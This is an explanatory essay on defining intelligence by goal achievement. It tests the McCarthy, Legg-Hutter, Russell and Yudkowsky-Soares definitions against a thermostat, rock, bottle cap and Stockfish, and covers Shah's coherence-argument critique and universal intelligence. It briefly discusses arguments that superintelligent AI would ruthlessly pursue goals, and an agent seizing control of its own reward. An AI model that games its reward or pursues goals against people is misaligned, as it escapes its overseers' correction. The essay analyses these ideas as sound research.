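# Defining intelligence as goal achievement: the thermostat and rock objection, and what it means for assessing AI

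## Intelligence defined by results, and four systems to test the definition on

Researchers in artificial intelligence often define intelligence by results, saying that a system is intelligent to the degree that it achieves goals. The definition covers people, animals, companies and computer programs, whatever goes on inside them. Critics object to this breadth. A thermostat achieves the goal of keeping a room at 20 °C, and one could even claim that a rock achieves the goal of staying where it is. Researchers have answered by adding conditions to the definition. The choice of conditions matters in practice because anyone who tests an AI system for danger needs some view of what makes a system capable and what it means for a system to pursue something.

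### Four wordings

The best-known short version comes from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 1955. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" and adds that it occurs in varying kinds and degrees in people, many animals and some machines. The word "computational" narrows the definition. If the goal is to get a jar off the top shelf, McCarthy presumably meant to count working out where to put the stepladder, but not being tall. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he tied intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether the doer is "human, or a Martian, or a mechanism".

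The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reached a similar definition by starting from psychology. They compared ten definitions of human intelligence and kept the features that recurred: an individual interacts with something outside itself, succeeds or fails relative to some goal, and copes with situations it could not have foreseen. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They regard learning and adaptation as implicit in the "wide range". They then turned the definition into a formula, universal intelligence, which adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives the simpler ones more weight. The emphasis on goals is common in the field but not universal. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), their companion survey, lists eighteen definitions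 by AI researchers, ten of which explicitly mention goals or ends. Roger Schank's does not; he defines intelligence as getting better over time.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the best-selling AI textbook, defines intelligence by the results one could expect. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he calls machines "intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives". A few pages later he adds that an entity's actions should be likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived.

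The words "expected" and "likely" are there to exclude luck, and Legg and Hutter illustrate why with a story. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" The player keeps the note after a yes and loses it after a no. By the thirteenth round, any sensible player has learned to answer yes. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who answers yes in that round. A dim player who has missed the pattern might answer no and live, but his better result would not make his answer the more intelligent one.

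The most recent of the four wordings comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), from the book's online supplement, calls anything that does the work of intelligence an intelligence. It divides that work into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is bringing about some outcomes rather than others.

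They separate the two because only prediction has something close to an objective score. Suppose a forecaster thinks the sky is 80% likely to be blue and 20% likely to be grey. If she earns points equal to the probability she gave to the truth, she does better by exaggerating. Putting 100% on blue earns 0.8 points on average, while the honest forecast earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Scoring by the logarithm of the probability fixes this. A forecaster who puts 100% on blue gets an infinitely bad score on the first grey day, and her best strategy is to report what she believes. Good predictors with the same information tend to converge because there is only one reality to check them against.

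Steering has a free parameter, the destination, so nobody can grade a system's steering without first establishing where it is trying to go. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and want opposite things. Someone who hates pineapple and ends up with a pineapple pizza has steered badly, but the same pizza is a success for someone who loves pineapple.

### Why these authors leave out the insides

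Yudkowsky and Soares defend their way of defining intelligence with a comparison to engines. A physicist explaining what an engine is might point to a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel as examples, and to a rock as something that is not an engine. The physicist might add that an engine converts non-mechanical energy into motion. This definition doesn't describe an engine's parts, because hamster muscle and a rocket engine have almost nothing in common except the conversion. A definition by function can therefore be very broad and still exclude some things, such as the rock, which converts nothing.

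On their view, intelligence is similar. The stock market predicts in one narrow domain. Today's price of Microsoft shares is a decent guide to tomorrow's, because people can get rich by correcting wrong prices. The chess program Stockfish steers in another, driving the board towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries. The market, Stockfish and a brain have little in common on the inside, so a definition that required a learning module, a deliberation module and some machinery of desire would not fit all three. Legg and Hutter make the same point about machines in general, which may have senses, bodies and surroundings totally unlike ours.

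Legg and Hutter think that listing mental abilities instead of parts mostly replaces one question of definition with another. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, which left abstract thinking to be defined. V. A. C. Henmon proposed the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge possessed, which raises the question of whether a library is intelligent. Legg and Hutter instead treat intelligence as the *effect* of such capacities. Reasoning, planning and learning matter because an agent without them would succeed less often, and a machine that succeeded through capacities no human has would be just as intelligent. Russell likewise explains perceiving, thinking and inventing by what they contribute to successful action.

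Yudkowsky and Soares also have a practical reason for defining intelligence by results. In another supplement to their book, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* (2025), they imagine an AI that does world-class science thousands of times faster than the best human scientists. People might protest that it is not truly intelligent because it reaches its conclusions in an unhuman way. On some definitions they would be right, but the effect on the world would be just as large. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore use the word for the capabilities, not the processes behind them. This seems a sensible choice for a book about what AI might do to people, and they don't object to anyone defining the word differently for another purpose.

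### Agents, environments, policies and utility functions

All four wordings rely on a few technical terms. An agent is an entity that perceives and acts. The word implies no merit, and *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) applies it to humans, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats. A commuter about to walk to work is an agent. Her environment is everything that she receives signals from and acts on, such as the sky, the forecast, the umbrella stand and the street. Her policy is the rule, explicit or not, that determines what she does next from what she has observed so far. For example, she might take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 20%. Her goal is to arrive dry, preferably with nothing to carry.

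A utility function is the formal version of such a goal. It assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose the commuter's function gives 10 to arriving dry with free hands, 8 to arriving dry with an umbrella, and 0 to arriving soaked. If the chance of rain is *p*, taking the umbrella yields 8 for certain, and leaving it yields 10 × (1 − *p*) on average. Taking the umbrella is better when 10 × (1 − *p*) is less than 8, or when *p* is above 0.2. The 20% rule is therefore the policy that maximises her expected utility.

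She need not have any of these numbers in her head. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, an observer can describe the agent as maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition, as Russell explains, is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The utility function summarises a pattern in the agent's choices, and there may or may not be anything inside the agent that corresponds to it.

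In Legg and Hutter's framework, the goal instead comes from outside the agent. The environment sends the agent a reward, a signal of how good its current situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. This lets a tester set a task for an agent that understands no language, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog.

Their framework specifies which signals pass between agent and environment, but not how either one works. It belongs with the behavioural definitions, which judge a system only by what it does. A process definition requires a particular way of working inside, such as search, learning or a model of the world. A game that Legg and Hutter use as an illustration shows how the two kinds of definition can differ. Someone tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads wins a dollar. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half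 the time, so the best policy is to guess "one" in every round. A player who has worked out the odds earns 50 cents a round on average, and so does a card with the numeral 1 printed on it. A behavioural definition rates the two equally in this game, while a process definition can rank the player above the card. (Other games may reveal a difference in behaviour too. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, the card wins 18% of rounds, and a player who keeps count and switches to "two" then wins 81%.) All four wordings are mainly behavioural, though McCarthy's is the least purely so. He complained that researchers could not yet "characterize in general what kinds of computational procedures we want to call intelligent", which suggests that he thought the procedures mattered as well as the results.

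### A thermostat, a rock, a bottle cap and a chess program

A simple thermostat consists of a sensor, a set point and a switch. In older wall models, the sensor is a strip made of two metals, one of which expands more than the other when heated, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. When the room cools below the set point, the strip bends far enough to close an electrical contact, which turns on the boiler. As the room warms up, the strip bends back and breaks the contact. Turning the dial changes the temperature at which this happens. Most designs leave a small gap between the switching-on and switching-off temperatures so that the boiler doesn't keep turning on and off. Electronic models replace the strip with a temperature-sensitive component and a chip, but the whole policy is still to turn the heat on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

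A rock at rest on level ground has no sensor, switch or motor. Gravity pulls it down, and the ground pushes up with equal force. Friction cancels a weak sideways shove. A harder shove makes the rock slide, and then it stays wherever it stops.

The bottle cap is an ordinary screw cap. Turning it along the threads on the bottle's neck presses the inside of the cap tightly against the rim, closing the gaps through which liquid could escape. Friction between the threads stops the cap from working loose, and if the drink is fizzy, the threads hold the cap down against the gas. When the bottle falls over, the cap keeps the drink in by being a solid object in the way. Somebody designed it for that job, unlike the rock, but neither has a sensor.

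Stockfish is a free chess program that plays far better than any human. It picks its moves mainly by searching. From the current position, it works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on for many moves ahead. At the end of a line of play, a small neural network scores the position, with higher scores better for Stockfish. The program then works backward from these scores to choose its move, assuming that Stockfish will always choose the move with the highest score and the opponent the one with the lowest. This procedure is called minimax, and the first chess programs also used it.

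Searching every line would take far too long, so Stockfish prunes the search by skipping some. McCarthy, who was among the first to propose the basic method, alpha-beta, explained in an interview for the Computer History Museum that if a move lets the opponent capture his queen, he doesn't normally go on to consider what else the opponent could do to him. Suppose Stockfish has found that move A leads to a score of +1 against the best reply, and the first reply it examines to move B leads to −9. Move B can then be worth no more than −9, whatever the other replies lead to, so the program drops it. Alpha-beta never changes the choice that full minimax would have made, but Stockfish also uses riskier shortcuts that sometimes do. Its developers train the network in advance, and the network stays fixed during play, so Stockfish does not improve by playing you.

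McCarthy was not much impressed by the chess programs of his day, which he thought substituted large amounts of computation for understanding. Behavioural and process definitions differ, among other things, on whether that should count against a program that wins. The sections below test each proposed condition on all four systems, because a condition that excludes the rock may still include the bottle cap, or may exclude Stockfish as well.

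## How the thermostat and the rock count against the definition

The thermostat and the rock raise different problems for the definition, and a good answer to one can fail to answer the other. Critics often mention them together, as if the rock were just a more extreme thermostat.

A thermostat's goal is the temperature set on its dial, so we can state the goal before seeing what the thermostat does. The thermostat senses the room's temperature and acts on it, and it can fail. If someone cuts the wire to the boiler, the dial will still point to 20 °C when the room is at 14 °C. The objection must therefore be that achieving such a goal is too easy to count as intelligence.

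A rock has nothing like a thermostat's dial, so anyone who says its goal is to stay put says so only because it stays put. If a hiker kicks it down a slope, the same person can say its goal was to reach the bottom. Nothing the rock does could count as failure, and the same reasoning applies to any object, so the objection here is that the definition excludes nothing.

The thermostat argument runs as follows:

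1. A system is intelligent to the degree that it achieves goals.
2. A thermostat achieves a goal, which is to keep the room at the temperature on its dial.
3. So a thermostat is intelligent to some degree.
4. But a thermostat is not intelligent at all.

Statements 3 and 4 can't both be true, so the critic rejects the definition in premise 1. The rock argument starts from the same definition:

1. A system is intelligent to the degree that it achieves goals.
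2. Whatever a system does, there is some goal that its behaviour achieves perfectly.
3. The definition lets us count that goal as the system's own.
4. So every system is perfectly intelligent.

A defender of the definition can accept that the thermostat has a little intelligence. The rock is much harder to dismiss, because if everything counts as fully intelligent, the definition can't distinguish a rock from a physicist. This is a problem even for someone willing to call rocks intelligent.

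If the goal belongs to the householder and not the thermostat, the thermostat argument fails at its second premise. But the same reasoning would exclude the chess program Stockfish, because its developers chose checkmate as its goal in much the same way. Premise 4 is the more promising one to challenge.

### McCarthy and Searle on thermostats

The most famous exchange about thermostats concerned beliefs rather than intelligence, but it raised the same question of how simple a system can be and still qualify. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, claimed that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". He gave a simple thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gave it no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on. He also didn't think that it understands the concept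 of "too cold", because those words are part of our description of the thermostat, not part of the thermostat itself.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who found such talk sloppy. But he thought it was useful because the same description in terms of beliefs fits thermostats that measure temperature in different ways, and because it can help with finding faults. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. The actual fault was a stuck valve. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't".

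McCarthy ascribed beliefs to thermostats but not to stones. One of his rules was to ascribe the fewest beliefs that still account for what a system does. Under this rule, a stone that never changes or does anything has no beliefs, because none are needed to explain it. He also found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, which are more complicated than thermostats, so complexity was not his test. His different treatment of the thermostat and the stone suggests that the two examples raise different problems.

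The philosopher John Searle quoted McCarthy's claim in 1980 as an example of what was wrong with "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Searle held that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, and that any theory denying these facts is false. He openly asserted this rather than arguing for it. But he did argue that a theory of mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and that a theory on which minds are everywhere can't do this. He also explained why people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we find it natural to speak of them this way, but he thought we can't infer anything about the door from how we speak.

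McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that Searle had misunderstood him and that he had not claimed that all machinery has beliefs. He argued that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only when it is the best way for someone to express what they know about it, which is sometimes true of thermostats. An adult might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child learns something true about the device through concepts she already has. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system if all sets were empty or had one member, but leaving 0 and 1 out of the number system would make it worse.

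Searle seems right that most people would say the thermostat has no beliefs. This matters a great deal for a theory of mind but much less for a definition of intelligence by results, because people who use such a definition are usually not trying to say what a mind is. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* asks readers not to think of "artificial consciousness" when they read "artificial intelligence". Part of Searle's demand still applies, though, because a useful definition of intelligence should distinguish more intelligence from less.

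### Can the thermostat just have a little?

A simple reply to the thermostat argument is that intelligence comes in degrees. Russell's phrase "to the extent that" and McCarthy's "varying kinds and degrees" both allow for this. A feather weighs very little, but that doesn't make the concept of weight flawed. On this view, premise 4 is too strong. A thermostat is *hardly* intelligent, which is close enough to the common opinion that the remaining disagreement is about words. It also makes little practical difference, because someone who ranks systems by how dangerous they could be will put the thermostat near the bottom and spend no time on it.

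This reply assumes that the thermostat will get a low score, which isn't obvious. A decent thermostat keeps the room within a degree or so of its setting all night, and a person with a boiler switch would do worse. Judged only on how well it achieves its own goal, it is almost perfect. To give it a score near zero, the definition must also include something else, such as the range of goals or environments the system could handle. Legg and Hutter's definition includes a "wide range of environments", but McCarthy's one-line definition doesn't include breadth. The reply that intelligence comes in degrees therefore works against the thermostat only on a scale where doing one simple job well gets a very low score.

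### The lectern that wants to stay where it is

The rock argument is older than the current debate about AI. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised it as a problem for his own theory. He was defending the "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The stance works for people, most mammals, chess computers and, in a modest way, thermostats. It works even for clams, which won't relax their grip on their shells until they are convinced that the danger has passed. An electrician once used it to explain to Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning, which "wants" to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

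Dennett then considered the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. The prediction is accurate, but if that means the lectern is an agent, Dennett wrote, "anything at all is." He argued that the lectern doesn't qualify, because we already knew what it would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

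A lectern that wanted to leave but believed the doors were locked would stand still, and so would a lectern with no desires. The lectern's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one account over another.

### A goal for every behaviour

Dennett's example depends on a whimsical story, but there is a general recipe for finding a goal that a given behaviour achieves perfectly, however strange the behaviour is. For any policy, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history that the policy could produce and 0 to every other history. The policy then gets a utility of 1 whatever happens, and no other policy can score higher.

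Suppose a system can either stay (S) or move (M) in each of four minutes. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible histories, from SSSS to MMMM. An undisturbed rock produces SSSS, so it is an optimal agent under a utility function that assigns 1 to SSSS and 0 to the other fifteen histories. If somebody kicks the rock in the third minute, it produces SSMS instead, and it is optimal under a function that assigns 1 to SSMS and 0 to the rest. We can write a function like this for each of the remaining fourteen histories. Some of these goals are easy to put into words, such as "keep moving" for MMMM. Others, such as the one for SSMS, are not, but a utility function is only a list of numbers and doesn't have to describe something anyone would want.

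Watching the system doesn't narrow down its goal much either. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the sixteen histories. SSSS is optimal under the 32,768 assignments that give it a 1, and under the one that gives every history a 0. An observer who sees the rock sit still for four minutes and assumes that it is optimal can therefore rule out slightly less than half of these possible goals.

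The recipe also works for systems that respond to what they sense. Suppose a thermostat reads "cold" or "warm" in each of the four minutes, then turns the heat on or off for that minute. A policy specifies an action for each possible sequence of readings so far. There are 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 such sequences, so there are 2³⁰ (about a billion) policies. One policy turns the heat on when it is cold and off when it is warm. Another does the reverse, like a thermostat with its contacts swapped. Each policy can produce 16 of the 256 possible histories of readings and actions, one for each full sequence of readings. If we give 1 to the 16 histories the backwards thermostat can produce and 0 to the other 240, it achieves that goal exactly as well as the working thermostat achieves its own. In the same way, a leaking bottle cap is optimal for the goal of leaking exactly as it does, and a chess program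 that loses every game is as successful at its own goal as Stockfish is.

### Shah's use of the construction

The objection matters for AI because some arguments about advanced AI begin with the claim that capable systems will act as if they maximise a utility function. The main support for that claim is a family of results known as coherence arguments. In a simple example, someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each improvement. She starts with an apple and pays to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple. She ends up with the apple she started with and three cents less. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* summarises these arguments as showing that, whatever you care about, you do best to give those things consistent numerical values and maximise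 the expected total.

One might further conclude that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals. On this argument, it would make no mistakes of this kind that humans could spot and exploit, so it would look to us like a maximiser of expected utility, and such maximisers pursue goals, often ruthlessly.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the last step in 2018. He agreed that we should expect a superintelligent agent to look like a maximiser of expected utility, but argued that everything else does too, by the construction above. (His version is much the same, but gives the agent a point for each step at which it follows its policy.) Shah gave the example of a robot that constantly twitches, which one could build by connecting a random number generator to some motors. Whatever the robot does, some utility function gives the highest score to exactly those twitches. Nobody can trick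 it out of its money, since it has no preferences to exploit. Yet it isn't trying to do anything, and it won't gather resources so that it can twitch more. Showing that an AI *can be described* as maximising utility therefore doesn't show that it has goals in the sense that worries people. The example also bears on definitions of intelligence, because Shah pointed out that such a robot could in principle contain an excellent model of the world that never affects its movements.

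*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* disagrees with Shah's overall conclusion but notes that others had made his starting observation before him. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, extends the observation to every object in the universe, since each one perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. The reply accepts that nothing about goals follows from this, but maintains that when it is a *good idea* to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to whoever is modelling it.

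A natural objection to Shah's construction is that it shouldn't attach utility to whole histories, since the woman with the fruit could then defend herself by saying that she enjoys trading in circles. Perhaps utility should depend only on the state of the world at each moment. This restriction excludes some behaviour, but it doesn't exclude the rock's. Suppose a system starts at position 0 on a line and takes one step left (L) or right (R) each minute, and its utility is the sum of the values of the positions it reaches. RLRL takes it to 1, 0, 1, 0, LRLR takes it to −1, 0, −1, 0, and RLLR takes it to 1, 0, −1, 0. Whatever the positions are worth, the total for RLLR is exactly halfway between the other two, so RLLR can tie with them but can never be the single best choice. Some wandering is therefore hard to describe as the pursuit of a goal. But if the system may also stay where it is, and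 position 0 is worth 1 and everywhere else is worth 0, staying at 0 like a rock is the best possible policy.

Shah argued that one needs a reason to assume that an AI system has preferences about states of the world. There may well be good reasons. Developers want systems that get things done, and training that grades a system on later outcomes will tend to weed out policies that go round in circles. Shah accepted considerations like these and thought it likely that people would build goal-directed AI, but he argued that these are facts about how people build AI, and mathematics alone can't replace them. This seems correct. The construction refutes an inference from coherence to goals, but it doesn't show that any particular AI system lacks goals.

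### Why degrees don't help with the rock

The construction establishes the second premise of the rock argument beyond serious doubt. It also shows why the reply from degrees fails here. That reply was supposed to place the thermostat near the bottom of a scale and Stockfish well above it. But if we may choose each system's goal after seeing what it does, the rock, the thermostat, the bottle cap and Stockfish all get the maximum score.

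Greer (2026), in *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence*, illustrates the difficulty by trying to give the rock a small score. Greer proposes that an entity has intelligence if it "behaves correctly, inside of the model for which it is defined". A rock that sits on the ground and slowly decays is behaving as a rock should. If someone throws it into a lake, it ought to sink, and floating would be unintelligent for a rock. Greer suggests that a rock might therefore have very small levels of intelligence and unintelligence, and humans much larger ones. But the proposal doesn't explain why the rock's level of intelligence is small when ordinary rocks behave correctly all the time. Greer also notes that pumice floats, and that we would have to recognise it as a new type of rock before we could call its floating intelligent. That looks like choosing the goal after the fact again. Greer adds that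 intelligence would also require intention or deliberate acts. This would presumably exclude the rock, but only through a condition added to correct behaviour.

The rock argument is weakest at its third premise, that the definition lets us count any goal we like as the system's own. Legg and Hutter's framework rules this out because the environment, not the agent, determines the reward. A rock in one of their tests gets whatever reward comes from doing nothing, which will often be low. Russell's wording is more vulnerable to the argument because it refers to a machine's own objectives. Somebody has to work out what these are, and the machine's behaviour may be the only evidence.

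Stating the goal in advance makes failure possible, which is a real improvement. If we say on Monday that the rock's goal is to stay at a particular spot, and a hiker kicks it on Tuesday, the rock has failed. But if no hiker comes along, it succeeds, and it will probably go on succeeding for years. The bottle cap passes even more comfortably, because its designer had a goal for it before it existed. Excluding these two takes some further condition, for example that the outcome would have been unlikely without the system, or that the system can get back to its goal after a disturbance. (Conditions of the latter kind have critics of their own, going back at least to the philosopher Richard Taylor in 1950.)

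### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Both complaints resurfaced in 2025, after Yudkowsky and Soares published their definition of intelligence as prediction and steering. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, observed that markets meet this definition. Prices predict scarcity and abundance, and steer resources towards the uses people value most. No one fully understands or controls a market, yet markets have brought prosperity rather than catastrophe.

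Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted much of this, since the stock market and Stockfish are among their own examples. (The review goes further by crediting markets with steering as well as prediction.) The market is much more impressive than the thermostat, but it too fits the definition, and some readers would rather leave it out. Including it does little harm to the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that *superhuman* steering towards the wrong destination would be deadly, and they can consistently hold that many things which predict and steer are safe.

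The review also charged that the definition is circular. If intelligence includes steering by definition, then every sufficiently intelligent system is an agent that shapes the world, and the danger becomes "a tautology about how all intelligent systems must behave". Another reviewer complained online that the two terms are so vague that intelligence means whatever computers can already do, which makes the claim that computers will be intelligent true but empty. *Reason*'s version has some force. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a commute without driving the car. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that very good prediction requires steering, because a scientist predicting the physical world has to design experiments, get stronger magnets when the first ones are too weak, and decide what to think about next. *Reason* replies that this shows only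 that some predictions are impossible for systems that can't act. A weather model that can run experiments may forecast better than one that can't, but it still doesn't control the weather.

The review is right that the definition alone can't establish that AI will be dangerous, for much the same reason that Shah's coherence theorems couldn't. Stockfish, for example, steers very well but has no influence beyond the chessboard. The case for danger has to come from facts about the systems people build, and the review is weaker on those facts. It describes language models as "prediction without steering" and claims that the parts of AI agents that set goals and plan rely on traditional, hand-built techniques. But developers also train the models themselves by rewarding them for completing tasks, so some of the steering is learned.

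Neither side discussed the rock at length, although it is a bigger problem for the definition than the market is. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with engines doesn't help, because nobody can check whether a rock is steering without first specifying its destination. If any destination is allowed, we can choose the place where the rock already is, and the rock then counts as having steered there.

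## First reply: success must hold across many environments

The first reply is that intelligence requires success across many environments. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence counts both the one job a thermostat does almost perfectly and the jobs it can't do.

### Actions, observations and rewards

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns, starting with the environment. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the observation "cold" comes with a reward of 0, "warm" with 1 and "hot" with 0.3. An agent that controls the heating in a room with these rewards earns the most by keeping it warm.

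The agent, π, is a policy that gives a probability for each action. The environment, μ, gives a probability for each observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far.

The value V of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward there. The total depends on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and earns 1 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 cycles the second is ahead. Researchers usually discount later rewards, but the choice of discount rate can also change the ranking. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. The heated room would qualify if its reward were at most 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second,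 and so on.

Since the environment sets the rewards, nobody can pick the goal afterwards. Legg and Hutter write that the framework would become "meaningless" if an agent had complete control over its rewards, because the perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward forever. They suggest the human equivalent might be taking drugs.

Legg and Hutter's set still includes environments that reward goals invented after the fact, but each is now only one part of the test. The earlier system, which can stay or move in each of four minutes, has sixteen possible histories. For each history, the set contains an environment that gives a reward of 1 at the end for exactly that sequence of actions and 0 for any other. The rock is tested in all sixteen environments and receives 1 in one of them and 0 in the other fifteen.

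### Why simple environments count for more

If the sixteen environments count equally, every agent averages 1/16, because an agent can't tell which environment it is in until the reward arrives. A physicist does no better than the rock. This is a small example of a "no free lunch" theorem, under which all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Some critics argue that such theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, which their measure doesn't use. It couldn't use them anyway, because there are infinitely many computable environments.

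Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests reward people for following this principle. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, although the formula fits the data equally well. Legg and Hutter want their measure to also reward agents, on average, for expecting simple patterns.

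Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A long random string usually has a high K because no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. The programs run on a particular general-purpose computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A program can also describe an environment, so an environment has a K too. Its weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight.

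The universal intelligence of a policy is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition, not a practical test.

### A toy version with three environments

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose there are only three environments: a heated room with a complexity of 1 bit, a guessing game with 2 bits, and chess with 3. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. (Real versions would need much longer programs.)

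| System | Room (1/2) | Guessing game (1/4) | Chess (1/8) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Learner | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Stockfish | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner beats the thermostat, but not by much. If it scored 0.5 in each environment instead of 0.8, its total would be about 0.44 and it would lose, because the thermostat is perfect in the room, which carries more weight than the other two environments combined. Stockfish is perfect in the most complex environment but gets only a quarter of the thermostat's total. When the set of environments is small, weighting by simplicity favours simple specialists.

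The learner does better when the full set of environments is counted. If it took 20 bits to describe a heated room, that environment would have a weight of about one in a million, and the learner could collect rewards in many other environments of similar complexity. But a specialist in a simple environment would still tend to score higher than a specialist in a complicated one.

### Deep Blue and a table of averages

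Legg and Hutter accept this consequence for chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very high V in chess. But chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else, so they conclude that its universal intelligence is very low. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

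Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a simple learner that keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action, for each observation. Nine times out of ten, the learner takes the action with the best average, and otherwise it acts at random. In a heated room that responds within one cycle, it should soon learn the thermostat's rule. If someone then swapped the wires, it would eventually learn the opposite rule, while the thermostat would keep doing the wrong thing. This seems a good reason to give the thermostat a low score, and we can apply it without looking inside either device.

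The table learner is still very limited. It can't learn to alternate between "up" and "down" because it ignores its own last action, though a version that remembers the last two steps can. Neither version plans ahead. Suppose that resting at the bottom of a playground slide gives a small reward each turn. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down on the next turn gives over five times the reward of resting for both turns. Both versions mostly rest, while a version that looks two rewards ahead climbs. Legg and Hutter argue that each improvement raises the learner's universal intelligence.

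AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, defines the maximum score on this scale, though no computer could run it. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its observations so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

A rock scores above zero on this scale. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. They note that even policies that "do nothing at all" are optimal there, so a rock does as well as AIXI. They use the example to separate complexity from difficulty, because an environment can be hard to predict but easy to succeed in. Rewards that every agent receives don't affect the ranking. But other environments reward only agents that keep still, and some of those have short programs. How small the rock's score is depends on the weights.

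### The choice of reference machine

The weights depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Legg and Hutter thought this was a fairly minor problem. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to K. They acknowledged that this could change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

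Even a fixed number of extra bits can greatly reduce an environment's weight, because each bit halves it and ten bits divide it by 1,024. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the example of an environment where one first action leads to full reward forever and the other leads to no reward ever again. We can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. If the rewarded action is to do nothing, the rock scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts by doing something else scores below 0.001, however clever it is.

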